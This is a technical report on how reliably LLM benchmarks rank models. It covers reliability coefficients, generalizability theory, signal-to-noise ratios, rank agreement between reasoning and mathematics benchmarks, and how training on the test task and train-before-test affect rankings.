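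Irrelevant text around a question can change how accurately a model answers it. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of made-up words before questions and ran each condition 20 times, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of the four benchmarks. Accuracy on individual questions changed more, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

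These changes didn't always cancel out. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points and moved from sixth of eight models to second. Zhang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the questions that changed for one model and those that changed for another. Pairing removes only the error that two models share, so it can't remove this kind.

Rankings on longer benchmarks move less by chance, but they still move. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K. The order in nine of the runs differed from the order over all runs combined, but every reversal involved the same three closely matched models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the ranked list with a diagram that has an arrow from one model to another only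 where the evidence supports it. Their method limits the chance of drawing even one false arrow, however often someone updates the leaderboard. By comparison, testing all 45 pairs separately at the usual 5% level would produce about two false arrows on average if the models were all equal. After two runs, there was enough evidence to order 41 of the 45 pairs with their method.

Those arrows apply only to GSM8K's existing items. Two of the models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and MiMo-7B-RL, were 0.8 points apart, and each did better than the other on some items. If they score around 90%, a new set of 1,319 problems could easily change the gap by 0.8 points.

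### Reliability coefficients

An error of 5 points is serious if the models are 3 points apart and harmless if they are 40 apart. Psychologists express this with a reliability coefficient:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

If true scores across a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 20 points and the error has a standard deviation of 5, reliability is 400/425, or 0.94. For closely matched models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5, the same benchmark has a reliability of 0.5. Because reliability depends on the models as well as the benchmark, quoting a coefficient without saying which models were tested is misleading.

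Reliability is also the correlation to expect between two equivalent versions of a test. There is rarely a second version, so researchers split the items into two halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the results. This is split-half reliability. Suppose the correlation is 0.60. Each half has only half the items, so the full benchmark must do better. A reliability of 0.60 means that 60% of the variance is true and 40% is error. Doubling the items halves the error part, giving 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown correction, where k is the factor by which the test gets longer:

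new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Going from 0.75 to 0.90 takes three times as many items. For a test the size of AIME, that means three years of papers.

Different splits give different answers. Cronbach's alpha avoids the choice by combining all the items at once:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores),

where k is now the number of items. Alpha is high when models that do well on one item tend to do well on the others, because the totals then vary much more than the separate items would suggest. In the table of four models and six items at the start of this report, the item variances add up to 0.94 and the variance of the totals is 2.19, so α is 0.69. Removing items 1 and 6, which don't affect the ranking, raises it to 0.76. Alpha assumes that every item measures the same thing equally well, and these two measured nothing.

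More seriously, neither split-half correlations nor alpha can detect an error that affects the whole test. If a confusing prompt lowers one model's scores on both halves, the drop is consistent, so it counts as a real difference in ability.

### Dividing the error by source

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, deals with this by giving each source of variation its own term. For a mathematics benchmark, a result depends on the model, the item, the prompt and the run, and on combinations of them. An item that is hard for every model doesn't affect the ranking. An item that is unusually hard for one model does, and so does a prompt that suits one model better than another. The error variance that matters for ranking is

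(model × item) / items + (model × prompt) / prompts + (everything else) / (items × prompts × runs),

where each bracket stands for a variance and each divisor is the number used. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between models divided by itself plus this error, so it reads like a reliability.

Suppose the variance between models is 0.010, a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that the model × item variance is 0.06, the model × prompt variance is 0.0025, and the remaining variance is 0.12, all from randomness in the answers.

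| Items | Prompts | Runs per prompt | Answers per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 1 | 4 | 120 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 120 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | No limit | 0.80 |

Running four prompts once each is better than running one prompt four times, because changing the prompt also produces a new random answer. With a single prompt, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.80, however many items the benchmark has.

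Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured a ceiling of this kind on benchmarks where another language model grades the answers, with the judge taking the place of the prompt in the formula. The study covered 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups), nine judges and three repeats. On MT-Bench, the highest coefficient a single judge could reach was 0.60. With only the six current judges, it was 0.80, so the ceiling depends heavily on which judges someone might plausibly use. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of grading each on a scale, the ceiling rose to 0.99, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

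This problem affects Omni-MATH, which uses a model judge, and tests of written proofs that also rely on one, but not benchmarks with a numerical answer key.

At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated judgments were exact copies because the service was returning stored responses. If Anand hadn't noticed, the judges would have seemed almost perfectly consistent.

### Signal and noise during training

Heineman and colleagues want benchmarks that help developers choose training data. They calculate a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio, which resembles reliability. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. Suppose a group of models scores between 30% and 50%, with an average of 40%, and a model's last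 checkpoints vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The signal is 20/40 = 0.5, the noise is 1/40 = 0.025, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

Checkpoints are convenient because they require no extra training. To check whether the noise between them reflects other kinds of chance, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more one-billion-parameter models, varying the random starting values in ten and the order of the training text in the other ten. Across benchmarks, the noise from these sources closely tracked the noise between checkpoints.

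They then tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts decision accuracy, the share of pairs that small and large models put in the same order. They used models trained on 25 collections of text. The small models had 60 to 750 million parameters and the large ones had a billion. The correlation across benchmarks was 0.79, so the ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. Signal alone and noise alone predicted it poorly, which makes sense, since a wide spread of scores between models doesn't help if each model's score varies just as much.

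Heineman and colleagues tried three ways to improve the ratio:

- **Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark.** Keeping the 16 subjects of MMLU with the best ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test. Low ratios sometimes pointed to bad items: of the 20 subjects in which an earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of questions, half were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.
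- **Averaging over the last checkpoints.** For the average score across all 30 benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.3%.
- **Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with bits per byte.** This measures how much probability a model gives to the text of the correct answer, adjusted for its length. On GSM8K the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0, and decision accuracy from 46% to 77%. On a version of MATH, decision accuracy went from 51% to 90%.

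The third change had by far the largest effect on mathematics. Before it, choosing training data by a small model's GSM8K accuracy was no better than chance, because models that small solve hardly any of the problems. But decision accuracy, as Heineman and colleagues define it, compares small and large models on the same measure. So good agreement in bits per byte shows that one can predict which large model will assign a higher probability to the correct answer's text, which isn't quite the same as predicting which will solve more problems.

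Their measure of noise also leaves out variation from the choice of items, as they acknowledge. A benchmark with few items could have a high ratio and still rank models differently if someone replaced its questions. Cutting MMLU to 16 subjects increases that risk and also changes what the test covers.

### How closely could two benchmarks agree?

If two benchmarks measure exactly the same ability, their errors will still keep them from agreeing perfectly. For ordinary correlations, psychologists use the attenuation formula. Independent errors don't change how two sets of scores vary together, on average, but they do widen the spread of each set, so the correlation shrinks:

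observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2).

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.90, their observed correlation will be about 0.90 × √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.66. Someone who saw only 0.66 might conclude that the tests measure rather different things. Even if the true correlation were 1, the observed one would be only 0.73.

In principle, dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two benchmarks' reliabilities recovers the true correlation. But the reliabilities are also estimates, and with few models the corrected correlation can exceed 1. The correction also fails if the errors on the two benchmarks aren't independent. For example, a faulty set-up that lowers the same model's scores on both benchmarks raises the observed correlation.

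Kendall's τ needs its own formula, and *STRABLE* (2026) supplies one. STRABLE is a benchmark for methods that learn from tables of data, and its units are whole datasets, but the algebra works equally well for items:

1. Each model has a true average score. On any one unit, its score differs from that average by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.
2. Over N units, the observed gap between two models is therefore normal, centred on the true gap Δ, with a standard error of σ√(2/N).
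3. The probability p that the benchmark puts the pair in the right order is Φ(Δ√N / (σ√2)), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.
4. Because τ is twice the share of pairs ordered alike, minus 1, each pair contributes 2p − 1 on average. Averaging this over all pairs gives the expected τ between the benchmark and the true ranking.
5. Two independent benchmarks of the same size agree on a pair if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Subtracting the probability that they disagree, 2p(1 − p), leaves (2p − 1)². The average of that over all pairs is the expected τ between the two benchmarks.

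On mathematics tests, we can use Wang's rule to estimate the standard error of the accuracy gap between two models that both score near 50%.

| True gap | Items | Chance of the right order | Expected τ with the true ranking | Expected τ between two such tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 30 | 71% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 10 points | 30 | 86% | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 5 points | 500 | 99% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

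The expected τ between two 30-item tests of exactly the same ability would thus be only 0.17 on pairs of models 5 points apart. Each test agrees better with the true ranking than with the other test, because a comparison between tests includes the errors of both.

Rankings from separate halves of STRABLE, with 54 datasets each, had an average τ of about 0.86. Extrapolating to the full 108 datasets gives a τ of about 0.90 between two benchmarks of that size and 0.93 between one such benchmark and the true ranking.

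As N grows, disagreement falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the hardest pair of models to separate. Two nearly tied models in the middle of the table can therefore keep τ down long after the winner is clear. On a saturated benchmark, though, the nearly tied models are usually at the top. A longer derivation, which allows models to suit some datasets better than others, shows that two models with very different strengths can also be hard to order, even when the true gap between them is large.

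The formula needs true gaps that nobody knows, but researchers can also estimate a ceiling by drawing smaller samples from a benchmark. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) did this for a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark collections for items matching a described use, such as solving puzzles. The researchers tested whether the items it found would rank eight models in the same order as an established test for that use. If the tool returned 40 items and the established test had 1,000, the smaller number alone would cause some disagreement. So they repeatedly drew the same number of items, 40 in this example, from the established test and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking on the whole test. The average τ over 50 draws is the ceiling for that number of items. If τ between the tool's items and the established test is well below that ceiling, they treat it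 as a sign that the two measure different things.

The ceiling is somewhat too high for this comparison because only one of its two rankings comes from a small sample, whereas Diddee and colleagues compared the retrieved items with an equally small sample from the established test. In terms of the derivation above, the ceiling is close to an average of 2p − 1, and the comparison is limited to an average of (2p − 1)². They also calculated a fairer reference value, the τ between two small samples from the same established test, and on most tasks it was fairly close to the ceiling. The τ for the retrieved items was often much lower, and on some tasks it was near zero or negative. Having too few items can't explain the disagreement on those tasks.

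## How far do reasoning and mathematics benchmarks agree?

When researchers test a wide range of models, two reasoning or mathematics benchmarks typically put 75% to 90% of model pairs in the same order. When they compare only a few of the best current models, agreement can fall to 50%, the level expected by chance.

### Benchmarks of all kinds

The broadest figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of benchmark results. It computed Spearman's ρ for every pair of benchmarks in a selected set and found a median of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If the scores are normally distributed, these two medians correspond to τ values of about 0.59 and 0.49. Two benchmarks from the same category would then put about 80%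 of model pairs in the same order, compared with about 75% for two from different categories.

Epoch AI's write-up contradicts itself in two places. The opening gives 17 benchmarks, but the description of the analysis gives 15. The description also gives 0.68 for pairs from the same category and 0.79 for pairs from different categories, but the opening has these two figures reversed. The opening is probably right about the order, because it also states that agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them.

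The individual correlations are based on little data. Developers and testers don't run every model on every benchmark, so Epoch AI kept only benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of two neighbours, ρ is 0.9 instead of 1. The models with both scores also aren't a random sample.

Release dates affect these correlations too, as they did on the leaderboard that Zhu examined. METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so the correlations for the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

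### Five mathematics benchmarks

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 11 open models on all 15 of its benchmarks, whereas Epoch AI had to use whatever scores existed. Five of the benchmarks test mathematics and five test general reasoning. The models come from four families and have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paper includes both the scores and a matrix of τ values, so readers can check the τ values against the scores. In this table, the first number is the published τ, and the number in brackets is the τ-b calculated from the published scores.

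| | AIME 2024 | AMC 2022–24 | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.65 (0.51) | 0.88 (0.92) | 0.75 (0.73) | 0.75 (0.75) |
| AIME 2024 | | 0.62 (0.50) | 0.71 (0.69) | 0.69 (0.66) |
| AMC 2022–24 | | | 0.70 (0.76) | 0.70 (0.77) |
| OlympiadBench | | | | 0.99 (0.99) |

The τ-b of 0.99 is below 1 only because two of the eleven models tie on OlympiadBench, at 61.8%. The two benchmarks order the other 54 of the 55 pairs the same way, so τ-b is 54/√(54 × 55), or 0.99. Without ties, τ would be 1 if the benchmarks agreed on every pair and 0.96 if they disagreed on one, so 0.99 would be impossible.

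AIME's average is harder to explain. The main results give 0.52, but its four published correlations average 0.67, the table of confidence intervals gives 0.66, and the published scores give 0.59. The main results also give lower averages for the other four mathematics benchmarks, but only by 0.02 to 0.06. Perhaps the matrix includes three extra models that Qian and colleagues held back to check their method. Those models are mostly weak at mathematics, so adding them would probably raise AIME's agreement with the rest.

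In every version, AIME agrees least with the other four, but 11 models aren't enough to be sure of that. The 95% interval for its average runs from 0.39 to 0.88, and the one for Omni-MATH runs from 0.61 to 0.90.

Near the top, the benchmarks disagree about the rank of only one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B finish in that order on all five benchmarks, except that the last two tie on AIME. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B is fifth on MATH-500, fourth on AMC, second or third on the two olympiad sets, and first on AIME, where it solved 16 of the 30 problems and Qwen3-32B solved 11. By Wang's rule, that five-problem lead is slightly too small to make chance an unlikely explanation.

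The general reasoning benchmarks agree with one another about as well as the mathematics benchmarks do. Their average τ is 0.70, compared with 0.74 for mathematics. The published values range from 0.56, between the reading test DROP and CommonsenseQA, to 0.85, between DROP and BIG-Bench Hard.

### How well does AIME agree with itself?

AIME's correlations with other tests look less poor when compared with the agreement between repeated runs of AIME itself. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 reasoning models 80 times each on four 30-problem contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, and the 2025 Harvard–MIT and Brown University tournaments. They tried 69 ways of ranking the models from a single run and compared the results with the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 runs. The best agreement was an average τ-b of 0.78 to 0.86, depending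 on the contest. Ranking by ordinary accuracy did slightly worse on three of the four. The problems were the same in every run, so all of this disagreement came from randomness in the models' answers.

Hariri and colleagues also ran each model once with greedy decoding, which removes the randomness by always choosing the most probable next word. Those rankings matched the 80-run rankings less well, with a τ-b of 0.74 on AIME 2024 and between 0.64 and 0.77 across the four contests. A greedy run is repeatable, but it measures how a model does under only one way of answering.

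Qian and colleagues write that they used greedy decoding, but their listed settings include a temperature of 0.7, which would make answers vary between runs. Under either method, one run of AIME 2024 might be expected to agree with a better measurement of the same 30 problems at a τ-b of around 0.75. In their scores, AIME's τ-b with sets of entirely different problems is 0.50 to 0.69. The two figures come from studies of different models, so the comparison is loose, but it leaves only a modest amount of disagreement to be explained by a difference in the ability tested.

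Using more questions improves agreement. When Hariri and colleagues pooled the four contests into one test of 120 problems, the best single-run τ-b rose to 0.87. Using more models makes the estimate of τ-b more stable. When they repeated the analysis on random subsets of 5, 10 and 15 models, the average τ-b hardly changed, but on AIME 2024 its standard deviation across subsets fell from about 0.21 with five models to 0.06 with 15. A τ from five models can therefore easily be off by 0.2 because of which five were chosen.

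### Does agreement with other benchmarks show quality?

Qian and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of a good benchmark. Their ranking-consistency score is a benchmark's average τ with the others in its domain, and they call scores above 0.7 high and below 0.4 low. They combine it with two other scores, which matter more.

The discriminability score is meant to show how well a benchmark tells models apart. It is

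(standard deviation of the models' scores / their average) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart).

For AIME this is (14.8 / 19.4) × √(51/55) = 0.74, and for MATH-500 it is (11.9 / 71.5) × √(48/55) = 0.16. This makes AIME look almost five times as discriminating, mainly because the formula divides by the average score, which is much lower on AIME. The models' scores are only about a quarter more spread out on AIME. At these averages, the standard error of a single score is about 7 points on AIME and 2 on MATH-500, so MATH-500 separates these 11 models more reliably. The 2-point threshold doesn't protect against this noise on AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

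The capability-alignment score uses pairs of models from the same family. An inversion occurs when the larger model fails an item that the smaller one solves, and the score is e^(−12 × inversion rate). No inversions give a score of 1, a rate of 5% gives 0.55, and 10% gives 0.30. The idea is sensible, because a question that small models get right and large ones get wrong may well have a faulty answer key. But a very hard benchmark scores well almost automatically. Llama-3.1-8B solved no AIME problems, so no inversions were possible, and AIME gets 1.00 for the Llama family.

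The overall quality score is

0.3 × (consistency + 1)/2 + 0.3 × discriminability + 0.4 × alignment.

AIME has the lowest consistency of the 15 benchmarks but the highest quality score, 0.79. This is possible because consistency has little effect on the score. Consistency ranges from 0.52 to 0.79 across the benchmarks, which changes the quality score by 0.04, while the range in alignment changes it by 0.26.

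Qian and colleagues also leave consistency out when they choose items for shorter versions of the benchmarks. Selections that used consistency produced rankings that correlated with the full ranking at a τ of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.93 for discriminability and alignment together. The comparison isn't quite fair, because consistency can be used to select only whole benchmarks, while the other two scores can be used to select individual items.

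The idea that good benchmarks agree with their peers also has a more basic problem, which is that the peers may be unable to tell the models apart. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of hard logic problems in Chinese, illustrates this. On five of seven existing reasoning tests, three frontier models scored within three points of one another. On the 195 base problems of *HyperLogic*, seven models ranged from 44.6% to 77.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 finished at least 16 points ahead of Kimi K3 in third place. If someone computed τ between this ranking and the order of closely bunched models on an older test, they would largely be comparing it with chance. A low τ would then count against the benchmark that separates the models better. (Even here, the 3.4 points between the top two could be chance.)

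The same thing happens in Qian and colleagues' scores. Qwen3-8B beat Qwen2.5-72B on both benchmarks. Its 1.2-point lead on MATH-500 is too small to show which model is better, but its 9.6-point lead on OlympiadBench is convincing if they used the usual text-only subset of about 675 problems. If the two benchmarks had disagreed, OlympiadBench would have been more trustworthy for that pair.

Benchmarks can also agree because they share a fault. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved half of MATH-500 but scored 0.0% on both OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Llama-3.1-8B, which did about as well on MATH-500, scored 0.7% and 0.2%. Omni-MATH has thousands of problems, so a score of zero from a model that can do competition mathematics suggests that the scoring failed to read the model's answers. If so, some of the agreement behind the τ of 0.99 comes from a shared scoring problem, which is the kind of agreement Campbell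 and Fiske worried about.

### Comparisons of 2026 models

Published comparisons of frontier models usually include only a handful of them. Dekoninck and colleagues have a third research benchmark, ArXivLean, which requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 scored 47.2% on it, Gemini 4 Argon 39.6%, GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 17.0%. On that month's ArXivMath, the first three finished in the opposite order and Kimi was again fourth. The two benchmarks order three of the six pairs of models the same way, so τ is 0.

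Opus 5.5 scored higher than Sol on the formal proofs in ArXivLean but lower on ArXivMath. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus may do well on formal proofs because it is better at coding, which is plausible. Sol's lead on ArXivMath seems reliable, since it was about ten points in each of three months. Opus's lead on ArXivLean is less certain, because it solved only six more of the 53 problems than Sol, which could be chance.

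A single τ from five models can be an unreliable measure of how well two benchmarks agree. Between ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv, the benchmark of false statements, τ was 0.8 in August, 0.53 in September (after correcting for a tie) and 0.4 in October, with the same five models and new questions each month. Every reversed pair involved Gemini 4 Argon.

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) compiles developer-reported scores for eight models. Seven have scores on both the science test GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set written by experts. The two tests rank 20 of the 21 model pairs in the same order, for a τ of 0.90. Only four models have scores on both the February 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament and IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers. For those four, τ is 0. Claude Opus 4.8 came first on the tournament and third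 on IMO-AnswerBench, while GLM-5.2 did the reverse.

These rankings don't establish that the science tests share an ability and the mathematics tests don't. The seven models range from 8.7% to 49.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, so most pairs are easy to order. On the mathematics tournament, the top three are within 4.2 percentage points, or little more than one problem in a contest of about 30. Developers also test their own models under different conditions, which may be enough to change the order of models this close.

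Hakimov and colleagues' own benchmark is very different: models play dialogue games such as giving clues, negotiating and finding their way around a map. For five models, its English ranking had a τ of 0.40 with GPQA Diamond and 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam. Nemotron-3-Ultra ranked third of the five at the games and last on both question sets. Hakimov and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few for these figures to be statistically significant.

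Agreement also varies widely for agents, systems in which a model plans and uses tools over many steps. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bandel and colleagues' Exgentic study found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. If these are values of Spearman's ρ, the two benchmarks that agree least rank roughly 61% of agent pairs in the same order, and the two that agree most rank 83% in the same order. Bandel and colleagues concluded that current agents suit particular kinds of task and don't generalize robustly. The range alone can't establish that, because noise also lowers correlations, and Patel and colleagues don't give the number of agents used to calculate them.

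The table below collects these results and two from earlier sections. The last column converts each coefficient to the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. For ρ and Pearson correlations, the conversion assumes normally distributed scores and is approximate.

| Comparison | Models | Range of models | Agreement | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 15 or 17 benchmarks | at least 5 per pair | releases from 2019 to 2025 at the widest | median ρ 0.73 | 77% |
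| Zhu, 12 benchmarks | 96 configurations | mixed release dates, to July 2026 | mean ρ 0.79 | 80% |
| Qian and colleagues, mathematics | 11 | open, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | τ 0.62 to 0.99 | 81% to nearly 100% |
| Qian and colleagues, general reasoning | 11 | same models | τ 0.56 to 0.85 | 78% to 93% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues, ArXivMath and FrontierMath Tier 4 | 28 | not stated | Pearson 0.95 | 90% |
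| Dekoninck and colleagues, ArXivMath and ArXivLean | 4 | leading models, September 2026 | τ 0 | 50% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues, ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv | 5 | leading models, August to October 2026 | τ 0.4 to 0.8 | 70% to 90% |
| Hakimov and colleagues, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam | 7 | small open models to frontier models | τ 0.90 | 95% |
| Hakimov and colleagues, Harvard–MIT tournament and IMO-AnswerBench | 4 | three close together, one weaker | τ 0 | 50% |
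| Hakimov and colleagues, dialogue games and two question sets | 5 | strong open and commercial models | τ 0.20 and 0.40 | 60% and 70% |
| Exgentic, six agent benchmarks | not stated | agents | 0.32 to 0.85 | 61% to 83% |
| Hariri and colleagues, one run against 80 runs of the same contest | 20 | reasoning models | τ-b 0.78 to 0.86 | 89% to 93% |

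## Why do benchmarks of the same skill rank models differently?

Chance accounts for much of the disagreement between contests as short as AIME, but benchmarks with thousands of items disagree too. There are at least two other causes: developers prepare their models for some kinds of question more than for others, and testers score answers in different ways.

Suppose that with equal practice, model X would score 70% on both GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice math benchmark, and model Y would score 65% on both. But Y's developer trained it on many multiple-choice questions, which adds 10 points to its MathQA score and nothing to its GSM8K score. Y now leads X on MathQA by 75% to 70% but still trails on GSM8K. Both rankings would hold on new questions from the same benchmarks, so making the benchmarks longer wouldn't make the rankings agree.

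### Practice for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, say a developer is "training on the test task" whenever knowledge of how a model will be tested influences what goes into its training. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 mixed instructions into the general text their models first learn from. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their mixture of text partly by checking which mixtures led to good benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method of predicting how closely each document resembles benchmark questions and keeping the top tenth of the text.

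This differs from contamination, where the benchmark's own items or answers are in the training data. A model can get a lot of practice at multiple-choice questions without seeing one from MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard contamination as a violation of the rules and practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers didn't ban such training, so other athletes took it up. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that most models have no public figures on the overlap, and nobody can measure it without the training data.

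To estimate the effect of practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention these practices at about that time, and fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N.

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the amount of computation used in training, α is how fast scores rise with log C, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. So θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same training computation, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

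Then they gave every model the same extra training before the test, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained much more from the training, as you would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

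They also produced the effect deliberately. Copies of the older models given the extra training beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and further training for both groups removed the lead. The adjustment therefore works when practice is known to be the cause. It is less certain that practice was the newer models' only advantage. The 600,000 problems are about 80 times as many as GSM8K provides for training, and a model may well learn some mathematics from them, as well as what the questions look like. If the newer models really had been better at word problems, that much training might have closed the gap too.

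The evidence that contamination wasn't the main cause is stronger. ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. Rewriting MMLU as a cloze test reduced the newer models' lead from 7 points to under 1.

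Practice also changed which family of models looked best. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 beat both Llama 2 and Pythia, a family of research models, at every level of training computation, and Pythia did no better than guessing. Afterward, all three followed about the same trend. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be quite different now.

### Train-before-test

If unequal practice makes benchmarks disagree, equal practice should make them agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on a much larger set of benchmarks:

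1. They began with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples and kept 24, mostly multiple-choice. They dropped seven because models had to write out answers, which is slow and too hard for the smallest models, five because more than a fifth of models didn't improve with training, and one because its ranking ran opposite to nearly all the others.
2. They took 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters.
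3. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training examples, making five passes at each of three learning rates (how much each example changes the model). A separate validation set decided which version to keep. This gave 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models.
4. They ranked the models on each benchmark's test items, once as released (direct evaluation) and once after the training, and calculated Kendall's τ for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

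The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Both exceptions involve Social-IQA, a test of common sense about people. Its τ fell from 0.74 to 0.67 with MathQA and from 0.72 to 0.59 with CommonsenseQA, which is supposed to measure much the same thing.

NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with no options to choose from, changed the most. Its average τ with the other benchmarks went from 0.23 to 0.74. As released, Qwen1.5-14B came 50th of 61 on it, one place below a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters. After training it came 14th. (These positions are from a chart that rearranges models whose scores are too close to separate.)

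Within mathematics, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, but that category contains only two benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K, neither of them hard by current standards. Under direct evaluation, the two agreed better with the common-sense benchmarks (0.64 on average) than with each other. After training, they agreed better with each other than with any other category (averages of 0.66 to 0.77). By Campbell and Fiske's standard, both convergent and discriminant validity improved. This pattern did not hold for the common-sense benchmarks, which agreed slightly better with question answering (0.81) than with one another (0.76).

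When Zhang and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt instead of training the models, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the increase to 0.76 that training produced.

### How much of the agreement is about size?

The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range of sizes makes benchmark rankings agree more. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for models of similar size and within separate model families, and checked whether noise could explain the result.

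| Comparison | Average τ, direct evaluation | Average τ, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| All models and benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Only benchmarks with over 2,000 test items | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Insignificant differences treated as ties (τ-b) | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Models under 1 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Models of 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Models of 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
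| Pythia models only | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Yi models only | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Noise explains only a little of the improvement. Size explains much more of it. Someone choosing among the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters would find that two benchmarks order 64% of pairs alike after the training, compared with about 60% before it. The Pythia models all learned from the same amount of text and differ mainly in size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and equal practice makes their rankings agree very well. The Yi models used similar amounts of training computation, and for them it does almost nothing. So train-before-test seems to be very good at recovering the order of models by scale, and much less good at separating models of the same scale. (Chance also affects their order more.)

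Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They measured it on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and research abstracts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. Under direct evaluation, rankings by perplexity matched benchmark rankings with an average τ of 0.48. When they trained the models on each collection of text and on each benchmark before testing, the average rose to 0.74.

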